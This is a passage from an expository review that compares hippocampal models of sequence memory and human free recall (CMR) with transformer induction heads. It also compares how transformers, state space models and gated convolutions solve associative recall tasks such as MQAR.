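The evidence for the buffer is only partial. Lisman and Otmakhova found at least four reports of hippocampal activity that continues after a stimulus ends, in humans, other primates and rabbits, though not in rats. In most of these recordings, only a small fraction of the neurons responded to a specific stimulus. Lisman and Otmakhova suggest that the buffer may instead be in the entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus, but nobody had tested whether that area holds several items at once.

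#### Comparison with heads that match several tokens

The weaker connections from A to C also help with overlapping sequences. If a connection that skips one item is half as strong as one to the next item, the three methods give these results:

| Cue | Connections from B only | With context neurons | With skipping connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | C 1, E 1 | C 2, E 1 | C 1.5, E 1 |
| D, then B | C 1, E 1 | C 1, E 2 | C 1, E 1.5 |
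| B alone | C 1, E 1 | C 1, E 1 | C 1, E 1 |

An induction head that matches only one token has the same difficulty as the network in the second column. In the text "A B C D B E A B", it divides its attention equally between C and E. The hand-built circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues can match two tokens. Two matching tokens precede C, one precedes E, and none precede the other six positions, so with β at 3, C gets about 94% of the attention and E about 5%.

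The skipping connections and the two-token circuit both use the item two places back as separate evidence, but they combine the evidence differently. Suppose the network has learned A B C, D B E, A F E and D F C, and the cue is A followed by B. Both C and E have followed B, and both have appeared two places after A. The skipping connections give C and E the same support, 1.5, so they can't determine which should come next.

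In the two-token circuit, one full match outweighs two partial ones. In this case C gets a total weight of e^(2β) + 1, and E gets 2e^β. The difference is (e^β − 1)², so C gets more weight if β is positive. Context neurons that respond only to B after A would also predict C. Levy reports that his model solves configural learning problems, in which the right response depends on a combination of cues, as it does here.

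### Correcting an item before moving on

When a network recalls a long sequence, small errors build up. The neurons of pattern A may activate most of pattern B's neurons, but miss a few and add a few wrong ones. This imperfect version of B then activates a worse version of C. Kleinfeld, Sompolinsky and Kanter had shown that a network can limit such errors if it completes each pattern as well as moving to the next. In 1999, Lisman assigned these two functions to different parts of the hippocampus.

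In his model, CA3 holds the connections from each item to its successor, and the dentate gyrus, a neighbouring region, completes patterns:

1. A becomes active in CA3, which produces an imperfect version of B.
2. CA3 sends this version back to the dentate gyrus, which restores the correct pattern for B.
3. The dentate gyrus sends the corrected B to CA3, which produces an imperfect version of C, and the cycle repeats.

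This proposal reversed the usual view of CA3 as the region that completes patterns. The anatomy made it plausible, because the dentate gyrus has loops of its own and exchanges signals with CA3 in both directions. However, the simulations by Jensen and Lisman had used a single network with little noise, and a simulation of the full two-network model was still in progress in 2001. In *Recall of memory sequences by interaction of the dentate and CA3*, Lisman, Talamini and Raffone (2005) kept the two functions but exchanged their locations, so that CA3 completes patterns and synapses in the dentate gyrus link each item to the next.

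A language model makes a similar correction when it selects a token from its vocabulary. An induction head's output may be a mixture that is mostly B, but once the model selects B as the next token, the next lookup starts from the exact embedding of B. Small errors therefore don't carry over, but if the model selects the wrong token, that error remains in the text.

#### Evidence from place cells

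Lisman's main evidence for the recall of sequences came from place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when a rat is in a certain area. As the rat crosses the area, the cell fires a little earlier in each successive theta cycle, an effect called phase precession.

Lisman and Otmakhova interpret phase precession as repeated recall of the path ahead. At the start of each theta cycle, the rat's current position activates the matching neurons, which activate those for the next position, and so on, up to six positions ahead. By the next theta cycle the rat has moved forward, so each upcoming position comes one step earlier in the series. A cell should therefore fire in about seven successive theta cycles, which roughly matches recordings.

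The interpretation also predicts that phase precession depends on new positions acting as cues. Skaggs and colleagues found in 1996 that precession was faster when rats ran faster. Hirase and colleagues found in 1999 that it did not occur in a running wheel, where a rat runs without changing its position. These results support the link to position but don't show that the cells activate one another in a chain. O'Keefe and Recce, who discovered phase precession, had suggested that it could come from two rhythms with slightly different frequencies.

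If Lisman's interpretation is right, the hippocampus begins each theta cycle much as an induction head performs a lookup, by matching the current item and retrieving its successor. But the hippocampus then retrieves several more items in sequence, whereas an induction head predicts one token. A language model produces a chain only when it generates text, with each predicted token added to its input before the model runs again.

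### Linking events to a ready-made sequence

In another group of models, CA3 already contains sequences before the event to be remembered occurs. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* proposes that these sequences form during development, and that the hippocampus stores a memory by changing the connections into and out of CA3, while those within CA3 stay largely fixed.

Suppose CA3 has a ready-made sequence of states y₁, y₂, y₃. To store A B C, the hippocampus links A to y₁, B to y₂ and C to y₃. If A appears again, it activates y₁, the fixed connections move CA3 on to y₂, and the outgoing connections turn y₂ back into B.

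Here the shift happens when the memory is read. The states serve as addresses, much like the position embeddings that GPT-2's pointer-arithmetic route appears to use. The lookup finds the address of the earlier A, and a separate mechanism, which doesn't depend on what A and B are, moves that address forward by one. Models of the hippocampus thus have counterparts to both routes a transformer can take from A to B.

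The addresses also help with overlapping sequences. If D B E uses the states z₁, z₂ and z₃, B has the address y₂ in one sequence and z₂ in the other. When recall starts at A, it passes through y₂ to y₃ and reaches C without competition from E. CopyNet can distinguish two occurrences of the same word in a similar way, by carrying over its place in the source. Cueing with B alone still activates both addresses.

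Bayati, Neher and colleagues (2018), in *Storage fidelity for sequence memory in the hippocampal circuit*, simulated this kind of storage and found that their network could retrieve a whole sequence from a single cue. The quality of retrieval depended partly on how reliably CA3 reproduced its own sequence. Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) based the addresses in their model on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Their network only has to learn simple movements from one grid state to another, rather than links between complex patterns. As it stores more items, it recalls each in gradually less detail, whereas Hopfield's network loses all its memories when it stores too many.

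### Learning from one occurrence

An induction head can use a new pair after one occurrence because training has already produced the general procedure, and the pair itself remains in the prompt. A model of the hippocampus has to store each pair by changing synapses, and the number of presentations it needs varies:

| Model | Presentations needed to store a new sequence |
|---|---|
| Hopfield | One in principle, since the formula adds each link once |
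| Levy | Usually many |
| Jensen and Lisman | One, but the buffer replays it many times |
| Models with ready-made sequences | One is possible |

In the Jensen and Lisman model, a buffer that holds the items for three seconds would replay them 15 to 30 times, so the animal's synapses would receive repeated training on events it experienced only once.

Ready-made sequences make fast learning easier because the network doesn't have to learn the transitions. *A Hippocampus Model for Online One-Shot Storage of Pattern Sequences* (2019) uses ready-made sequences to store each incoming sequence in a single presentation. *Sequence Learning in a Single Trial* describes a spiking neural network based on hippocampal circuitry that can learn a sequence of any length in one trial, provided it has already learned the objects. Induction heads have a comparable limit, because they must already have learned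 to match and copy the tokens involved.

The likeness is stronger for storage and recall than for how the procedure arose. In the models with one-way connections, researchers chose a learning rule that links each item to its successor because this seemed biologically plausible. Elhage and colleagues instead trained a general network, the transformer, to predict the next item and then found the procedure inside it. Because researchers specified the connections or the learning rule in the hippocampal simulations, they know where the shift comes from, but nobody has traced it in the same way in an animal's brain.

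### What rats remember about order

Experiments on rats show that the hippocampus matters for remembering order. Fortin, Agster and Eichenbaum (2002), in *Critical role of the hippocampus in memory for sequences of events*, gave rats five odours in a row, an average of two and a half minutes apart. The odours were household spices mixed into cups of sand, and each trial used a new random selection in random order. Three minutes after the last odour, the rat chose between two odours from the series and received a reward for picking the one that had come earlier.

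After training, the researchers damaged the hippocampus in seven rats and performed sham surgery on seven others. They then compared how often each group chose correctly, where guessing gives 50%:

| Odours between the two choices | Control rats | Rats with hippocampal damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.4% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 67.1% |

The damaged rats did reliably better than chance only when they had to compare the first odour with the last. In a second task, rats had to distinguish an odour in the series from one that had not been in it, and both groups were correct about 90% of the time by the end of training. The damaged rats still had trouble with order but not recognition when Fortin and colleagues compared tests that the control rats found equally hard. So the damage did not simply make the odours harder to smell or remember.

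The task required memory of a new series after one presentation, as an induction head's lookup does. But the rats had to judge which of two non-adjacent odours came earlier, rather than which odour followed another. A rat could answer from a rough sense of when it had smelled each one. If it instead replayed links from one odour to the next, pairs that were further apart should have been harder, or at least no easier. The control rats did better on those pairs, which fits a rough sense of time more naturally than a chain of links.

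Agster, Fortin and Eichenbaum (2002) ran a companion experiment on sequences that share items, reported in *The Hippocampus and Disambiguation of Overlapping Sequences*. They modelled the task on Levy's version of the problem. Rats learned two sequences of six odours, A B X Y E F and L M X Y P Q, choosing between two cups at each step. Locked lids forced the right choice for the first four steps, which took the rats through the start of one sequence and the shared X and Y. On the fifth step they chose freely between E and P, and the correct choice depended on which odours had come before X and Y.

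The researchers first alternated the two sequences. Three rats with hippocampal damage from a neurotoxin no longer did significantly better than chance on the fifth choice. They still did well on the sixth, where the preceding odour was enough to identify the answer. Five rats with damage from a heated electrode also got worse at first but recovered after five more sessions.

When the sequences alternated, a rat could succeed by choosing the opposite of what it had chosen on the previous trial. The researchers therefore ran a further experiment with the sequences in random order. Three rats with hippocampal damage now did as well as three controls when the choices followed one another quickly. With a 30-minute delay before the fifth choice, the damaged rats fell to chance while the controls continued to do well.

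Rats can therefore tell overlapping sequences apart without most of their hippocampus, as long as they don't have to remember the beginning for long or deal with much interference. This fits Levy's idea that the hippocampus supplies context, but it doesn't show what form that context takes. The right choice could come from neurons that represent X after B, connections that skip the shared items, or a general memory of which sequence is under way. The rats were also trained for a long time on the same two sequences, whereas induction heads work on new pairs.

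A closer behavioural test would present a new series of odours once, give the rat one of them again, and reward it for choosing the odour that came next. The alternatives would have to include odours from just before the cue and from later in the series, so that the rat could not choose correctly from familiarity or a rough sense of time alone.

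## Models of human recall compared directly with induction heads

In free recall, people name the words of a studied list in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall its neighbours on the list, with a similar preference for what came next. Psychologists have explained this with models in which recalling a word brings back the context in which it was studied, and that context brings back other words. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compared one of these models with induction heads and reported that the two are similar in mechanism as well as behaviour.

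### Two regularities in free recall

Suppose a list reads "light, cat, table, water". Someone who recalls "cat" and then "table" has moved one place forward, a lag of +1. Moving from "cat" to "light" is a lag of −1. Counting such moves over many lists gives the probability of each lag.

Michael Kahana described two regularities in these probabilities in 1996. After recalling a word, people tend to recall another that was near it on the list (temporal contiguity), and they move forward more often than backward (forward asymmetry). The most likely lag is +1, followed by −1, +2 and −2. One-way links from each word to the next, like the successor connections in Hopfield's network, would explain why +1 is the most likely lag but not why −1 comes second.

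### A context that drifts

In 2002, Marc Howard and Kahana proposed the temporal context model, which links each word to a slowly changing context instead of to the next word. Sean Polyn, Kenneth Norman and Kahana extended it in 2009 into the context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), which also covers other ways in which people organize their recall, such as grouping words by meaning. Ji-An and colleagues used CMR, in which the context changes with every word:

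t_i = ρ t_(i−1) + β c_i

Here t_i is the context after word *i*, and c_i is what that word adds to it. The parameter β sets how fast the context changes, and ρ keeps the length of t_i at one. In the simplest version, each studied word adds its own vector, f_i, so the context is a fading record of recent words.

The model stores each word with the context from just before it appeared, using two outer-product memories:

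W = sum of f_i t_(i−1)ᵀ, which leads from a context to words

U = sum of t_(i−1) f_iᵀ, which leads from a word to its old context

When someone recalls a word with vector f, the model mixes that vector with the word's old context:

c = (1 − γ) f + γ U f

It then updates the present context with c, using the first formula, and multiplies W by the result. The support for each word on the list is the dot product of the present context and the context stored with that word. A softmax can turn the support into probabilities.

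For example, suppose the list is A B C D E, with β = 0.6 and ρ = 0.8 during study, and someone has just recalled C. To keep the arithmetic short, let c replace the present context completely. The support for each word then depends on γ:

| Word | Lag | γ = 0 | γ = 0.57 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
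| D | +1 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| E | +2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

With γ at 1, the model uses only C's old context. This context is equally similar to the contexts before and after it, so it supports B and D equally. With γ at 0, the model uses only C itself. C became part of the context only after it appeared, so it supports D and E but not A or B.

The forward preference therefore comes from C's own vector, and the support for earlier words comes from C's old context. With γ at about 0.57, the two are combined in the same proportions as during study. Their sum then points in the same direction as the context stored with D, so D gets the most support. With γ at 0.8, the order of support is D, B, E, A, leaving out C because the person has just said it. People show the same order of preference.

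### Attention curves and fits

Ji-An and colleagues built a prompt from the 100 most common English tokens in random order, followed by the same sequence again. The first copy corresponds to studying a list and the second to recalling it. For each token in the second copy, they measured an attention head's pre-softmax score for the same token in the first copy (lag 0), for the token after that one (lag +1), and so on. They then averaged these scores over the whole prompt.

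In GPT-2 small, the head with the strongest induction behaviour was in layer 5. Its average scores were higher for tokens within two places of the earlier occurrence than for tokens four or more places away, and higher for tokens after that occurrence than for those before it. Human recall shows both patterns.

The researchers then fitted CMR to each head's scores at the 11 lags from −5 to +5 by adjusting four parameters (γ, β for study, β for recall, and a scale factor). They defined the CMR distance as the mean squared error of the fit divided by the variance of the scores.

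In GPT-2 small, the distances formed one cluster around 0.1 and another around 2.4. Ji-An and colleagues counted heads below 0.5 as CMR-like, partly because many heads with distances of 0.6 to 0.8 had curves unlike those of people. They plotted the share of CMR-like heads in each layer instead of reporting a total. These heads were most common in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 small and of larger models, including Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and the Pythia family. A stricter threshold of 0.1 gave much the same pattern.

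The baseline was a bell curve, also with four parameters. Across 12 models, the 20 heads with the strongest induction behaviour had an average distance of 0.11 from CMR and 1.0 from the bell curve. The baseline may have been weak, so this gap may overstate CMR's advantage. If the variance in the distance formula is the variance across lags, a flat line also has a distance of 1. A bell curve can be flat or have a narrow peak at +1, so it should fit heads that peak there better than a flat line does.

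Some heads outside the usual definition of an induction head also fitted CMR well. One was a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token. This is possible because, as the worked example shows, the support also peaks at lag 0 when γ is 1. A low CMR distance therefore doesn't show that a head attends to the token after the earlier occurrence.

Across training snapshots of the Pythia models, the fitted values of β rose early in training, while the prediction error on the repeated prompt fell sharply. The final values were in about the same range as those fitted to people. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that a β below 1 may be useful because it spreads support over several neighbouring items, so a person or model that fails to retrieve the next item can continue from one close by.

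### Removing the CMR-like heads

To test whether these heads matter for ordinary text, the researchers disabled the 10% of heads with the lowest CMR distances and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. They measured the effect on 2,000 passages from a large collection of web text, using Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score. In most models, disabling the CMR-like heads reduced in-context learning more than disabling random heads, most clearly in GPT-2 and Qwen-7B.

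Ji-An and colleagues caution that other heads can compensate for removed ones, and that some property other than resemblance to human memory may explain why removing these heads hurts in-context learning. The second point is serious because the strongest induction heads tend to have low CMR distances, so removing them should hurt in-context learning whether or not their curves resemble human ones. A more informative comparison would remove heads that are equally good at induction but differ in how well they fit CMR.

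### The mechanisms, term by term

Ji-An and colleagues also compared the model's equations with the two induction circuits. They concluded that CMR corresponds to Q-composition:

| | K-composition | Q-composition | CMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first lookup finds | The preceding position | The earlier occurrence of the token | The earlier occurrence of the word |
| What it retrieves | The preceding token | The position of that occurrence | The context before that occurrence |
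| What supplies the shift | The first lookup | Learned weights that move the position forward | The word's own vector, added to its old context |
| What the second lookup compares | The current token with stored predecessors | The new position with all positions | The new context with all stored contexts |
| What it retrieves | The successor | The successor | The successor |

In this comparison, U acts as a duplicate-token head and W as the induction head. Both matrices are attention without the softmax, as in other outer-product memories. The context takes the place of a position embedding, but it changes with each word, so the model has to compute it step by step, whereas a transformer can process all positions in a prompt at once.

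The shift also works differently. GPT-2's pointer-arithmetic route can move any position forward with the same operation, whatever token is there, whereas CMR has to add the intervening word to the old context to reach the next one, because the next context depends on that word.

The match with Q-composition also depends on γ. When γ is 0, U has no effect, and the model compares the current word directly with contexts that contain each word's predecessor. The shift then happens at storage, as in K-composition, with the drifting context in place of a previous-token head. If β is also 1, each context contains only the preceding word, and W becomes the outer-product memory with shifted keys. Ji-An and colleagues show that CMR then recalls a list in exactly its original order. So CMR includes something like both routes, and γ determines how much it uses each.

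Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger transformers. One reason for doubt is that Pythia, Qwen, Mistral and Llama use rotary embeddings, which rule out the usual form of pointer arithmetic. Yet these models also have heads that fit CMR well. Those heads probably produce their CMR-like curves by K-composition, unless the models represent positions in the residual stream in some other way.

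### How the curves develop in training

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch and measured the same kind of curves during training. In the small model trained on WikiText-103, the number of heads whose scores peaked at lag +1 rose from 4 before training to 20 out of 144. About seven heads would peak there by chance if all 21 lags compared were equally likely, so the count somewhat overstates the change.

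The scores of these heads fell gradually on the forward side but not on the backward side. The researchers measured the forward decline by fitting the curve e^(−lag/τ). Most values of τ were between 2 and 4 tokens, so the scores fell to about a third over that distance. In people, contiguity extends over a much wider range of times, and Mistry and colleagues found no sign that their models retrieved such a broad context.

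They also found that doubling the strength of the position embeddings raised the average induction score from 0.0024 to 0.0055, on a scale where a perfect induction head scores 1. They suggest that similar embeddings at neighbouring positions provide the link in time that induction heads need. If so, a search for one position would also partly match the positions around it, which could produce contiguity without a drifting record of recent words. But these induction scores are very low, and the small model reached only 0.05 even with the largest training set. These heads may therefore be a poor guide to those in fully trained language models.

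### What the models predict

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) examined what models predict, which an attention curve doesn't show. They gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, then repeated one word from the middle. They averaged the predictions over 5,000 random orders to cancel out links in meaning between particular words.

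Most of the models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated one, and showed no preference for its other neighbours. This behaviour was closer to serial recall, in which people repeat a list in order, than to free recall. But Llama's predictions were nearly flat, and the base version of Mistral, which had not been trained to follow instructions, favoured repeating the same word.

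The softmax can reconcile these results with the curves that Ji-An and colleagues found. If a head's score for lag +1 is 3 higher than its score for lag +2, the softmax gives lag +1 about 20 times as much weight, so a gradual slope in the scores can become a single peak in what the head retrieves. The human curves describe the words people recall, so it is fairer to compare them with the models' outputs than with the scores, and the outputs resemble them less.

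Removing induction heads reduced the peak. In the instruction-trained version of Mistral, the successor's probability was 4.3% with one induction head removed and 1.4% with 100 removed. Removing 100 random heads gave 6.9%, perhaps because some of those heads counteract the induction heads. Base Gemma was an exception, since removing 100 random heads also lowered its peak, from 7.1% to 0.5%, compared with 0.2% after removing 100 induction heads.

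Testing a model with a single repeated word may also underestimate what it can do. The researchers gave Llama and Qwen several examples of a list of 14 letters followed by an exact copy, and then a new list to copy. The instruction-trained Llama, which had barely favoured the successor before, now moved to the next letter with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it to 0.90. The examples seem to make the model use an ability it barely shows after one repetition.

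### Episodes that share an item

In free recall, the drifting context also helps to keep events apart, because each occurrence of a repeated item on a list has a different context. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether language models can distinguish such occurrences. They hid five short episodes with the same middle token, such as "B A H" and "X A M", among hundreds of random tokens. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one episode, such as "X A", and the correct continuation was its third token, M.

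Most transformers gave the highest probability to the right token but also gave some to the endings of other episodes. This fits either CMR or an induction circuit that matches two tokens, because a partial match supports the wrong ending in both. Removing induction heads often made the models worse at separating the episodes. Most models also did better on episodes near the end of the prompt.

The study included Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, two state space models, which carry a fixed-size state forward and have no attention heads. In a simpler test, where one token recurred several times among random ones, both models favoured the tokens that had followed it, as the transformers did, so a preference for lag +1 doesn't require an induction head. Both state space models were less reliable at separating overlapping episodes. Disabling the 5% of Mamba's internal channels that contributed most to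 the right answer reduced its preference for the successor by 98%, while disabling 5% at random reduced it by 6%.

### Broader comparisons with the brain

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, compared transformers with a model of the hippocampus and the cortex around it, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine. This model moves through a space and predicts what it will encounter next. It represents its location by a vector g and updates it with each movement:

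new g = σ(g W_a)

During training, the model learns a separate matrix W_a for each movement *a*, such as a step north. A fast-weight memory links each location to what the model observed there. Apart from some constant factors, one step of recall is attention without the softmax. Locations serve as both queries and keys, and observations serve as values. Whittington and colleagues built a transformer with this structure but restored the softmax, and its learned position vectors resembled the firing of grid cells. They base the relationship between the memory model and transformers on the equations, because similar firing patterns alone would not establish it.

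In the original model, the memory can look up a location from an observation, as well as an observation from a location. It could therefore find where A occurred, move one step, and read out B, so the shift would happen during reading. The transformer version can't look up A's location this way because its queries and keys contain only locations.

Its task calls for a different ability, learning how movements combine, which lets the model predict some transitions that induction can't. In one example, the model encounters a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig, and then turns west. The right prediction is the cat, because the four steps form a square. An induction head couldn't predict this because it would have no earlier pig to match.

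*Key-value memory in the brain* makes a more general comparison, proposing that the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, stores keys and the neocortex stores values. Keys stored separately can be easy to tell apart while the values preserve detail, and forgetting may often be a failure to find a memory that is still there. But this division doesn't determine whether the memory stores B as the value for key A, as induction requires.

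The same paper describes another possible source of contiguity. If a memory gives events random addresses that change slowly, events close together in time will have similar addresses. Looking up an old address would then support neighbours on both sides equally, as CMR does when γ is 1. To favour the successor, the memory would need something more, such as each word's contribution to later contexts in CMR.

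### What a fitted curve can establish

A close fit shows that CMR can reproduce a head's average scores at 11 lags. It doesn't identify the mechanism, because CMR can produce a forward peak with or without looking up the old context. Ji-An and colleagues also made the comparison after induction heads had been discovered, and they knew both the circuit and the human data when they chose the model, the range of lags and the threshold. Nobody had used CMR to predict that trained transformers would contain such heads.

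The similarity in the equations doesn't depend on the fits. To explain how people recall lists, psychologists had designed a model of memory that finds a word's earlier occurrence and favours its successor. Mistry and colleagues also cite some evidence for this account from recordings in which brain activity during recall returned to its pattern during study, as expected if recalling an item brings back its context. These recordings support context retrieval in people, but they can't show that an induction head does the same.

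An experiment inside a transformer could test a prediction of CMR that the fitting didn't use. Ji-An and colleagues illustrate human-like recall with γ at 0 and β at 0.7 during both study and recall. With these settings, each token should contribute about half as much to the match as the token after it, because the contributions are multiplied by ρ², or 0.51, at every step back. An experimenter could replace the tokens before the earlier occurrence one at a time and measure how much the head's score for the successor falls. Every replacement should lower the score in roughly these proportions if the head works like CMR, whereas only the nearest one would lower it if the head matches a single token.

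## Whether other networks that solve associative recall use the same circuit

Several of the older systems could do associative recall. Given an item from a list, the Neural Turing Machine found the next one, and given a letter, the fast-weight network of Ba and colleagues found the digit paired with it. Their scores would prove that they contained an induction circuit if no other circuit could do this. Researchers now use associative recall to compare transformers with newer architectures, and some have examined how the trained networks solve it.

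### The modern version of the task

The 2014 task had a short list of items and a single query, and the answer was the item that came after the queried one in the list. Later versions used key-value pairs but still had only one query. For example, after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3.

Gated convolutions solved this version perfectly at most sequence lengths. These networks mix each token with earlier ones in proportions that depend on distance, then multiply the result by another function of the input. They predicted ordinary text less well than transformers did, and Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, traced most of the gap to recall. They looked at tokens that completed a pair of neighbouring tokens already seen in the same text but rare in the training data. These made up 6.4% of the text and accounted for 82% of the average gap. At about 360 million parameters,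 a transformer had a perplexity of 1.98 on them, compared with 3.83 for Hyena, a gated convolution model. On all other tokens the two were almost equal, at 10.62 and 10.75.

The older task had missed this weakness, so Simran Arora and colleagues designed a harder one, multi-query associative recall (MQAR). For every token that has occurred before, the network must output the token that followed it. In their example, the network reads

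A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2

and then has to fill the blanks in

A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

with 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The single-query task had used fewer than 50 different tokens and put the query in a fixed place, whereas their experiments used 8,192 tokens and many queries at varying distances. If each blank takes up one place, the five queries here come 10, 8, 8, 8 and 16 places after the keys they repeat.

A transformer with two layers and a width of 64 solved MQAR at every length tested, up to 512 tokens. The gated convolutions needed a width at least equal to the sequence length to exceed 90% accuracy. They apply the same filters to every text, so those filters must cover in advance every possible distance between a key and its earlier occurrence.

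Simran Arora and colleagues also describe a way to solve the task by measuring distances. A program compares the tokens, finds that the two A's are 10 places apart, and builds a filter that brings forward whatever is at the right distance. This resembles method M, which also calculates how far back the match is, and it needs neither a previous-token head nor attention. Gated convolutions with such filters could solve much longer sequences at a nearly constant width. The filters are hard to use in a language model because it's difficult to keep them from using future tokens, but they show that an induction circuit isn't the only solution.

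The Neural Turing Machine paper used associative recall in 2014, eight years before Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads using repeated random sequences. Ba and colleagues used a version of the task with letters and digits in 2016. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, mistakenly credit the task to Olsson and colleagues, which makes it look as if researchers derived it from the induction-head circuit.

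### How large a one-layer transformer must be

For ordinary transformers, there is a proof that a single layer is a serious handicap. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, require the network to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. If there was no earlier occurrence, it must output a special symbol. They prove that a one-layer transformer that does this for all sequences of length *n* must satisfy

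h × m × p ≥ (n − 1) / 2C

where *h* is the number of heads, *m* the embedding dimension, *p* the number of bits of precision, and C a constant. The size therefore has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. This holds if the vocabulary is no larger than *n*.

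In the proof, Alice has a string of *k* bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice doesn't know which one, and she can send him only one message. To be sure Bob can learn his bit, she has to send at least *k* bits.

They turn this into an induction problem by writing a sequence together. Bob writes a symbol before each of Alice's bits, a "?" before the one he wants and a 0 before the others, and a final "?" at the end. If Alice's bits are 0, 1, 1, 0 and Bob wants the third, the sequence is

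0 0 0 1 ? 1 0 0 ?

The token after the earlier "?" is 1, Alice's third bit, so a transformer that solves the induction task would output the bit Bob needs.

In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the final "?" is a weighted average over all positions. Each position's contribution depends only on its own token, its place in the sequence and the final "?", so Alice can add up the contributions of her bits without knowing where Bob put his first "?". For each head, she sends him the weighted average of her values and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds the contributions of his own symbols and computes the output. Alice's message has about h × m × p bits, up to the constant C, and it must have at least *k* bits for Bob to answer correctly.

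The result holds for any position encoding, any functions for computing queries, keys and values, and any calculation after the attention layer. But it applies only to networks that answer correctly on every sequence, and it bounds only the product of the number of heads, their dimension and their precision. As *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out, bounds of this kind don't show that a given number of heads must fail at every dimension and precision.

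The proof also requires each key to contain information about only one token. If a key could also include the previous token, which is the information a previous-token head supplies, Alice could no longer calculate her share, because one of Bob's symbols comes before each of her bits.

The bound also does not apply to networks without attention. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) proves that state space models combined with feed-forward layers can solve associative recall with a parameter count that grows very slowly with vocabulary size. This shows that a solution exists, but training might find a different one or none.

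### Architectures that supply the shift

The "smeared key" models of Olsson and colleagues let each key include the previous token's key, in a proportion that the head learns.

A toy example shows why the proportion matters. Let the text be "a b c a", with a special start token in front, and let a full match score 5, as in the earlier examples. The head's attention at the last *a* is then:

| Share of each key that comes from the current token | Attention on *b* | Attention on the two *a*'s |
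|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.003 | 0.990 |
| 50% | 0.316 | 0.632 |
| 20% | 0.880 | 0.088 |
| 0% | 0.974 | 0.013 |

With the first setting, the head is an ordinary one-layer head and repeats the current token. With the last, its keys are shifted by exactly one position, so it performs induction without another layer. It still has to learn the proportion, match identical tokens and copy the token it attends to.

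One-layer models with smeared keys did learn in context, and deeper ones did so earlier in training. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of ordinary one-layer and two-layer models, because those differ in many ways. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for greatly increased in-context learning, but they warned against inferring too much about large models.

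Many newer architectures contain a similar mechanism, called a short convolution. In Mamba, it combines each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, using separate weights for each dimension. Some dimensions can then hold the current token while others hold the previous one, so the network doesn't have to blend the two as smeared keys do. Access to the neighbouring tokens is built into the architecture, but the network learns how to use it during training.

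Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a one-layer transformer got 2% of MQAR answers right without a short convolution and 99% with one applied before the queries, keys and values. Applying it only to the keys worked equally well, as the smeared-key experiment would suggest. Applying it only to the values also worked, which is harder to explain, because if the filter covers only earlier tokens, as Mamba's does, it can't add B to the value stored at A. Okpekpe and Orvieto did not look inside the model to find out how it used the convolution.

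They suggest that the ordinary one-layer transformer failed for lack of memory or expressive power, citing the bound of Sanford and colleagues. But the bound doesn't seem to explain this failure, because the transformer also failed on sequences of 256 tokens at a width of 2,048, which is large enough to satisfy the bound. The transformer may have been unable to represent a solution for some other reason, or training may have failed to find one.

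### Where each network stores the association

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained seven architectures on associative recall with 32 key-value pairs and one query, then tested where each network had stored the link between a key and its value.

Suppose the text is "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C". The researchers replaced the earlier C with another token, so the network could no longer tell that 3 was the answer. They then ran the network on the altered text, but replaced the vector entering the second layer at one position with the one from a run on the original text. If this restored the answer, the vector contained the missing information.

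They did this at three positions. If restoring the vector at the value (3) works, the first layer has already stored the key there, as a previous-token head does. If restoring the vector at the query (the last C) works, the first layer has already found the answer. If restoring the vector at the key (the earlier C) works, the second layer does the whole lookup. For models with a width of 256, the average probability of the right answer was:

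| Architecture | Original text | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |
| BaseConv | 8.5% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
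| H3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

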